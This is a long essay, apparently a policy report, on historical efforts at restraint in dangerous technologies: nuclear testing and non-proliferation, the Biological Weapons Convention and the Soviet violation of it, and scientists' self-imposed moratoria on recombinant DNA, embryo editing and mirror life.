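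Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US defence department, attribute the islanders' suffering to a faulty fallout forecast rather than to the size of the bomb. The forecast took too little account of debris in the stratosphere. Before the test, scientists had also scaled up measurements from a small explosion in the Nevada desert, with less than a ten-thousandth of Bravo's power, and estimated that the inhabited atolls were well clear of danger. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers had calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit and had radioed it to the test team eleven days before the test. They also argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as high and wide.

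The historian Alex Wellerstein is less forgiving, and in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013) calls the disaster "utterly avoidable" despite the uncertainties. A hydrogen device tested on a coral reef in 1952 had produced similar fallout, but the wind carried it over open sea. The only monitors seem to have been on islands, so many planners came to believe there had been little fallout. For Bravo they again chose a reef, which an explosion breaks into heavy radioactive grains that soon fall back to earth. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that the team knew how to reduce fallout by using a barge in deep water, and did so for other tests in the series, but put Bravo on land to attach more instruments. Even this accident was therefore partly a choice, since the team accepted more fallout to get better data.

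Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. Better forecasting could have protected them, but it would not have changed what a 15-megaton bomb would do to a city. The weapon was built for that purpose, and its designers understood the effect well enough. Ignorance made testing hydrogen bombs more dangerous, but the much larger danger of using them came from the decision to build them.

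The accident also made restraint more popular. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a halt because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might catch up by breaking the agreement. But public pressure continued, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they kept testing underground.

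### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most ambitious attempt at restraint came in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international body to control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites two historians of the plan who saw this as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly.

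The difficulty was who would go first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union would have to stop its programme and let inspectors in. Soviet leaders saw this as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) stresses that they would not accept strict monitoring and penalties. Hatz's sources also mention excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Robichaud adds that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat.

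The plan failed because the two governments had no way to check on each other that did not leave one of them at a disadvantage. More knowledge of the weapon would not have saved it, since everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

### Kennedy's forecast

By the early 1960s most analysts thought the bomb would spread to any country able to make it. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His forecast drew on a secret study in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973.

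| Countries on McNamara's list | What they did |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Built one secretly in 1967 and has never confirmed it |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Never built one |

McNamara chose his candidates fairly well, since half of them built the bomb. But he expected many more countries to follow as costs fell, and only Pakistan and North Korea did. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, counting the United States, Russia, Britain and France. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons, and that forecast was also too high.

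The gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure how much restraint achieved, because the forecasters may simply have been wrong about how many governments wanted the bomb. Robichaud points out that they treated largely political obstacles as technical. The forecasts may instead have been reasonable, and governments may have prevented them from coming true, partly because the forecasts alarmed them. Governments' actions make this at least plausible.

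### What slowed the spread

The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on limits to their own weapons, but found it easier to agree on limits for other states. Hatz cites an argument that this became possible only once each could destroy the other, so that both preferred a world with few nuclear states. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no deadline. All other members promised never to acquire the weapons, and in return could have civilian nuclear technology under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

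At first the treaty was weak. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with weapons programmes of their own. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". India's 1974 test of what it called a peaceful explosive changed that by showing that countries outside both alliances could build a bomb. Membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975, and the countries that sold nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export rules. Today the treaty has 191 signatories.

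Controls on material work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants remove the others. For reactor fuel, in which 4% of the atoms are uranium-235, a plant must remove about 825 of the other 993. For a bomb, at 90%, it must remove nearly all of the remaining 168. Inspectors can therefore watch a small number of large plants, and some people hope chip factories could be monitored in the same way to control AI. But the treaty allows countries to make their own reactor fuel, and a country that does so has already done most of the separation needed for a bomb.

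Inspections have had to improve too. Under the basic agreement, each state declares its own nuclear sites and inspectors check what it has declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that was discovered only around the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary, and 140 states have accepted it.

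Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had thousands.

Governments that still wanted the bomb faced sanctions and sometimes attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Robichaud thinks sanctions have a mixed record against determined states but have deterred others from starting.

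He suspects that a shared norm mattered even more than these pressures. Most governments came to see nuclear weapons as having little military or political value, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty to keep their region free of them. The norm's effect is hard to separate from the other causes, since a government that has no use for a bomb, or cannot get one cheaply, may also find it easy to condemn nuclear weapons. People also dispute whether the whole arrangement did more good than harm. Trager mentions critics who argue that sharing civilian technology led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

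### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa had its own uranium and enrichment plant, and it built its weapons while its apartheid government was isolated and fighting a war in Angola. By 1989 that war was ending, the Soviet threat was fading and a new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to restore relations with other countries. He ordered the destruction of all six weapons. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and inspectors could then examine its records and material.

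South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. In return they received economic help and security assurances, including a Russian promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 have made such bargains much harder to recommend.

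North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused the country of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The United Nations responded with sanctions, which have hurt the country's economy but have not ended its weapons programme.

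Inspectors caught North Korea more than a decade before its first test, so other governments knew about the program, but they could not find a penalty severe enough to make its leaders give it up. An attack would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Outsiders did not need to force South Africa to disarm, because its government's reasons for having the bomb had largely disappeared.

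### Testing and arms limits in 2026

The existing nuclear powers face weaker limits than other states. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Most nuclear states stopped testing anyway. By the end of 2025, North Korea was the only one known to have exploded a nuclear weapon this century. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, though his energy secretary then said they would not involve nuclear explosions.

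New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It could be extended only once, and that extension ran out in February 2026. In AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the breakdown of such agreements among the worrying signs.

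SIPRI estimates that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that 4,012 warheads were deployed, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. SIPRI expects it to start rising in the coming years, as dismantling slows and countries deploy new weapons faster.

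### How far this counts as success

The danger from nuclear weapons would probably have grown a good deal if the bomb had spread further. Nine nuclear states form 36 possible pairs of opponents, whereas 25 would form 300. Each extra state would also have brought more chances of an accident or a theft. The danger would not have grown in proportion to the number of pairs, because most of them would never have come close to war.

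The most dangerous pair of nuclear states, however, has existed since 1949. By Robichaud's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. A war between them could have caused a catastrophe even if no other country had built a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent them from building those arsenals. Earlier attempts to stop the race, including Szilard's appeal, the Baruch Plan and the advice of October 1949, had all failed.

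Restraint also took a long time to work as well as it did. Robichaud counts about three decades of strengthening the rules, prompted in part by India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. States had time to do this because a new nuclear state usually needed years to build a dangerous arsenal, and because nobody used the weapons in the meantime. A single history can't show how much of that was good judgement and how much was luck.

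Trager concludes from cases like this one that states rarely agree to arms control that would weaken the strongest among them. The later cuts are a partial exception, since the world now has barely a fifth as many nuclear weapons as the two superpowers had at the end of the Cold War. But the United States and Russia made those cuts after their rivalry had eased, and each kept enough warheads to destroy the other.

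## Biological weapons: a ban that one signatory broke in secret

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, which use germs or the poisons that some organisms make to cause disease, without waiting for a rival to do the same. By 1972 governments had agreed on a treaty to ban these weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

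### Why the United States gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. American laboratories could still work on defences. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the arms control researcher Leitenberg calls the announcement "highly unusual and unanticipated".

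One reason Nixon gave for renouncing biological weapons was that they were unpredictable. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes them as easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. The United States lost little by giving them up, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also stood to gain if other countries followed, because even poorer ones could afford such a cheap weapon of mass killing.

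The weapons were not necessarily useless. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the American programme just as it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work. But a weapon can perform well in trials and still add little to an arsenal full of hydrogen bombs.

Politics also influenced Nixon's decision. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants such as Agent Orange in Vietnam. When he renounced germ weapons, which the army was not using, he also announced that he would seek to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war. He ended the use of defoliants in 1970 but let the army keep using tear gas with some restrictions.

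Nixon also made a moral case, warning that biological weapons might start global epidemics and harm future generations. This overlaps with the military case, because a disease that armies can't control also threatens people far from any war. It is therefore hard to know whether Nixon would have given up a weapon that was just as cruel but more useful.

### What the convention bans

Britain had also given up its biological weapons by then, and it proposed a treaty to ban them. Earlier arms talks had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal but changed its position in 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

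Members of the treaty promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) also lists their use as prohibited. Nearly every country has joined. Medical and defensive research remains legal, so the purpose of a laboratory's work can determine whether it is breaking the treaty.

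The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Fluegel (2025) says in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the treaty functions as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders decided to start a much more ambitious programme based on genetic engineering. They therefore made the decision before they signed the convention, and they did not reverse it after signing.

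Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which outwardly made civilian medicines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

Soviet motives for the programme are still unclear, because Russia keeps the documents secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists for a history published in 2012, but could not establish whom the weapons were meant for. Zilinskas's partial explanation is that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses.

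Soviet officials also suspected that the United States had never stopped, and American intelligence encouraged this suspicion. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book, the US government ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that the false belief may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

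### The Sverdlovsk release

In spring 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how staff removed a clogged exhaust filter and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it. The anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. Nobody knows the true number, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

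That explanation was false but hard to disprove from abroad, because people sometimes catch anthrax by eating infected meat. Inhaled anthrax is rare in nature, so it would have pointed to the plant. But outsiders needed medical records or access to the city to show which kind the victims had, and the convention gave them no right to either. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

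The full scale of the programme came out only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Even they could not explain everything, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. In 1992, 20 years after the signing and 13 years after the anthrax release, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention, and ordered it to stop.

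Despite the admission, Russia again officially denies that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and Russia's military biology institutes remain closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia had kept part of the programme, but they acknowledged that the situation might be better than people feared.

### Why there are still no inspectors

In the 1990s members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Some governments wanted to continue without the Americans. But the talks ran by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explains.

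The American objection was partly sound. Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. Lewis mentions that negotiators once considered restricting breweries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 suitable laboratories and factories, one of which makes weapons. If inspectors always identify the weapons site but also wrongly accuse 2% of the others, they will accuse about 21 sites, 20 of them falsely. The government could then claim that the accusation against the weapons site was false too.

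Relying on intelligence instead of inspections can go badly wrong. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. The Soviet case suggests that even imperfect inspections might have been useful. Inspectors in Sverdlovsk could have examined the patients rather than trying to work out what ambiguous equipment was for. Regular visits to American sites might also have weakened the Soviet belief that the United States was cheating, though leaders who expected deception might have dismissed the findings.

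Members returned to the question in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", but the disarmament blog The Trench titled its response *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Fluegel saw a real political opportunity after decades of American reluctance, but noted in December that nothing further had happened.

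The working group has moved faster since then. When it met in December 2025, members had agreed on about half of its draft report. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed, at least provisionally, on 75% by the end of the February 2026 session. The figure reached 93.5% in August. These percentages overstate the progress, because the negotiators left the hardest questions until last. In February they still disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding, and the United States questioned that wording again in August. Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the draft. Agreement on any paragraph also has no effect unless members accept the whole report.

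CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". When the final session opened on 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to reach consensus within the week so that a review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Agreement would not in itself create an inspectorate, because the draft proposes another working group to continue discussing verification.

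### Did the ban fail?

There is a strong case that the convention failed. The Soviet Union, one of the two countries that settled its final wording, broke it on a huge scale for two decades, and the other members could neither prove the breach nor stop it. The convention also gave the Soviet Union a reputation for having renounced biological weapons while it was expanding its programme.

CBW Events nevertheless describes an "underlying success", because biological weapons did not become widespread, as many commentators had feared they would. Attacks have also been rare, though Lewis goes too far in saying that nobody has used such a weapon except on a salad bar and in a subway car. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and somebody posted anthrax spores to American offices in 2001 (Tucker, 2002, *A Farewell to Germs*). Still, the best-known attacks since 1972 have been small,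 and none was an act of war between states.

But the rare use of biological weapons is weak evidence that the ban worked. The Soviet Union ignored the treaty, yet it is not known to have used its new weapons in war. Something else must have held it back, such as fear of nuclear retaliation or doubt that the weapons would work as planned. Nor was the treaty the reason the United States and Britain gave up their biological weapons, because both did so before it existed. The weapons' low military value probably mattered more.

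Scientists may have promoted the Soviet programme partly to fund their own field, and officials may have expanded it partly because of a false belief about the Americans. If so, the programme's size, with its dozens of facilities, is a poor guide to what the weapons could have achieved in a war.

The ban probably did more to discourage other countries. Governments without nuclear weapons had more reason to want a cheap substitute, and biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, required no scarce material. Yet few countries are known to have built biological arsenals. Some would have decided against it anyway because the weapons are so hard to control. Others may have held back because they didn't want to break a promise that almost every country had made. Nobody knows how many would have built the weapons if they had been legal.

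The ban may also have lowered the weapons' military value. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov publicly warned that his country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind. After 1972 a Soviet leader could not openly make that threat without admitting to a violation, and weapons kept secret could not deter an attack. The two explanations for restraint therefore overlap, which makes it impossible to say exactly how much each contributed.

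If states held back mainly because biological weapons had little military value, that restraint could weaken as the technology improves. Guterres warned in December that AI and other new tools are making biology's destructive power "more accessible". Lewis agrees that AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons, but thinks it does not make them easier to use or give governments more reason to use them. If he is wrong, the world will depend more heavily on a treaty that still has no way to verify compliance.

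### What the builders knew

People who build biological weapons set out to make something deadly, whereas civilian biologists sometimes cannot tell in advance how dangerous an experiment will be. Soviet officials also had early evidence of what an accident could do. Zilinskas writes that in the late 1930s a researcher at a military institute unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, then travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. Officials concluded that the institute had endangered the city, so they moved the institute to an island, where the work continued.

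Sverdlovsk fits the same pattern. The plant had a filter because its managers knew that the anthrax must not escape. Replacing the filter would have prevented the release, but better science would not have. An ordinary maintenance error killed dozens of people because the Soviet Union had decided to make anthrax in a city, in breach of a treaty.

Ignorance of the other side's intentions did the most damage. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project, and a mistaken belief about American germ weapons helped drive the expansion of the Soviet germ weapons program. Uncertainty about the weapons themselves had the opposite effect in Washington, where some argued for giving up germ weapons because epidemics were impossible to predict.

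## Biologists who stopped their own research: recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror life

Civilian biologists asked their own field to hold back from potentially dangerous research on recombinant DNA in 1974, edited embryos in 2015 and mirror life in 2024. They were not competing with a military enemy, though some stood to lose grants, patents or years of work.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. As Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong*, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 1972 to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. The monkey virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and other biologists worried that gut bacteria might carry its genes into people. The following year Stanley Cohen and Herbert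 Boyer put recombinant DNA into living bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied.

Nobody knew how serious the danger was. Berg and a small group of colleagues feared that harmful bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics, or that harmless ones might acquire genes that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment and took place in city laboratories, which Issues in Science and Technology contrasts with the remote sites of the Manhattan Project. David Baltimore, one of the group, recalled that there were some experiments they didn't want to see done at all.

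In July 1974 the group published an open letter calling for a moratorium, or agreed temporary stop, on the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or using DNA from tumour viruses. Blue and Hogan call this the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. The letter had no legal force, but biologists broadly complied. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and most of them relied on government grants.

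The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could resume. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants began to draw up guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

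They decided to match the precautions to the estimated risk. The safest experiments would need only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones would need restricted access, safety cabinets and, at the highest risk, sealed laboratories. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory security from P1 to P4. Private companies did not have to follow them.

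Research under these rules showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In the decades since, biologists have done such experiments routinely in ordinary laboratories without causing an epidemic. This is better evidence than the lack of accidents before 1979, which proves little because the precautions might have prevented them.

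Competition put some strain on the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing other teams to put insulin genes into bacteria, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again. The next year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to use its P4 facility. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, beat them to human insulin by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated as less risky than using human DNA. Its insulin went on sale in 1982, so the restrictions had made the research more awkward but did not keep a valuable product off the market.

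Many critics of Asilomar object to how few people had a say. Blue and Hogan argue that such meetings let the developers of a technology decide which questions count, while the public waits for experts to say when to worry. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and set aside the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons, though the Soviet Union was already planning weapons based on the same techniques. Many participants also wanted to keep Congress from intervening. According to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, they feared "heavy legislation" if they failed to agree.

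Berg thought the meeting had succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. That defence is reasonable, because a four-day meeting could hardly have settled what genetic engineering was for. But participants at another meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the approach no longer suited the times. Opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, and many scientists now had commercial interests in the outcome.

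Experience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought. On the evening NIH announced its rules, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research at all. A local review board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976 to question the scientists and hear their opponents. In February 1977 the city adopted rules that went further than NIH's, requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. The research went ahead, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

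### Edited embryos

In 2015 Berg helped organise another meeting modelled on Asilomar. By then a tool called CRISPR had made it cheap to cut and change DNA at a chosen point. A patient's children do not inherit edits to the patient's blood cells, but an edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Biologists worried that CRISPR might cut in the wrong place, with results that nobody could reverse. Some people also objected to choosing children's genes even if the method worked perfectly.

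This time the organisers invited ethicists and lawyers. The participants discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but supported laboratory research. In October the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, took a similar position. It said doctors should edit human genomes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). An international summit in December called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. None of these statements set an end date or created a body to detect violations.

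In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born the next year. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells, in families where the father had the virus. Doctors already had simpler ways to stop a father infecting his child. The edits did not copy the natural variant that protects some people, so nobody could be sure what they would do. Several American scientists had known of the plan, but none warned the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

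The experiment was dangerous because of what scientists did not yet know about editing embryos. The 2015 statements had described these gaps, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway. In 2019 Berg and other scientists published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*, calling for a global moratorium on using edited sperm, eggs or embryos to make children. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself following a public debate. Governments did not agree to a moratorium. The organisers of a third international summit, in 2023, still called such editing unacceptable "at this time".

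By the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed another birth of a gene-edited child, but investors had become interested. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, planned to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the method could be made safe. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members probably had a commercial reason too, since a scandal over edited children could damage trust in treatments for existing patients.

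A ten-year stop would last into the mid-2030s, but governments would need to enforce it. American law keeps regulators from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but Congress has to renew that ban every year, and a company could move to a country without one. The medical need is small at present because most couples who might pass on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Parents who want taller or cleverer children might be a much larger market, and critics object most strongly to that use.

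### Mirror life

Mirror life does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses only one form to build its DNA and one to build its proteins. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. It could work like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms might have trouble recognising it because their molecules would not fit its reversed ones.

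Until recently, some biologists wanted to build mirror bacteria. Ornes describes a workshop in Virginia in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They chose mirror bacteria, which might show how cells work and manufacture drugs that last longer in the body. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation gave $4 million that year to a group that hoped to build mirror cells. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but hardly anyone had followed this up. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was at the workshop, says no immunologist attended.

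People outside the field revived the worry. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, had been studying catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt that included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then took them to ecologists and immunologists, none of whom could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group of scientists tried to disprove that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

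Timothy Hand, an immunologist who joined them, at first saw no problem, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. But antibodies come late in an immune response, after other immune cells have detected the invader with receptors that recognise molecules of a particular handedness. If these cells fail to detect a mirror bacterium, the later defences may never start properly. Glass had spent much of the previous 20 years working on synthetic cells and "started feeling ill" as he went through the arguments. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers who had begun work on a mirror cell around 2018 describe how they came to oppose it.

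In December 2024 the group published its warning in *Science*, with 38 signatories and a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first. They argue that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness. It could enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, as ordinary bacteria do all the time, and multiply if the immune system failed to clear it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

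Adamala and colleagues did not think safeguards would make mirror bacteria safe. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might undo this, and someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living cell. The group therefore recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or make a complete mirror genome, and that funders refuse to support such work, but they wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

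Other scientists and institutions soon took up the warning. In February 2025, at another Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, as two of the original signatories report in Think Global Health. More meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not fund the work. In 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief recommended putting international guardrails in place well before anyone can create such an organism.

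Much of this activity has the same funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported Esvelt's early research and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that signatories set up to continue the discussion. That fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. Independent checks are therefore valuable. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a German government committee on biological safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings.

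The restraint so far is voluntary, but it seems to be holding. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research groups were known to be working on mirror organisms. Yet earlier in the year Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium even on work aimed directly at creating a mirror organism. Policy researchers have suggested banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, which would add a clear rule but no inspectors to check compliance.

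### The case against stopping early

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks it is too soon to restrict basic research. Zhu (2025) explains that the laboratory took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long. A living mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, assembled correctly. Since 2016 the laboratory has also been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and is still years from success. Zhu wants to continue because a mirror ribosome could speed up the search for new drugs against cancer and other diseases.

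Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant and later helped to write the warning, would stop at the mirror ribosome. She thinks the path from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Such a limit would hamper Zhu's research, which gives Zhu a reason to oppose it, but that research could have real medical benefits. Evans et al. (2025) criticise the *Science* warning for its lack of detail on where research should stop. Banning only the last step might let laboratories continue until a mirror bacterium was almost trivial to make, but banning all work that could help to make one might stifle biochemistry.

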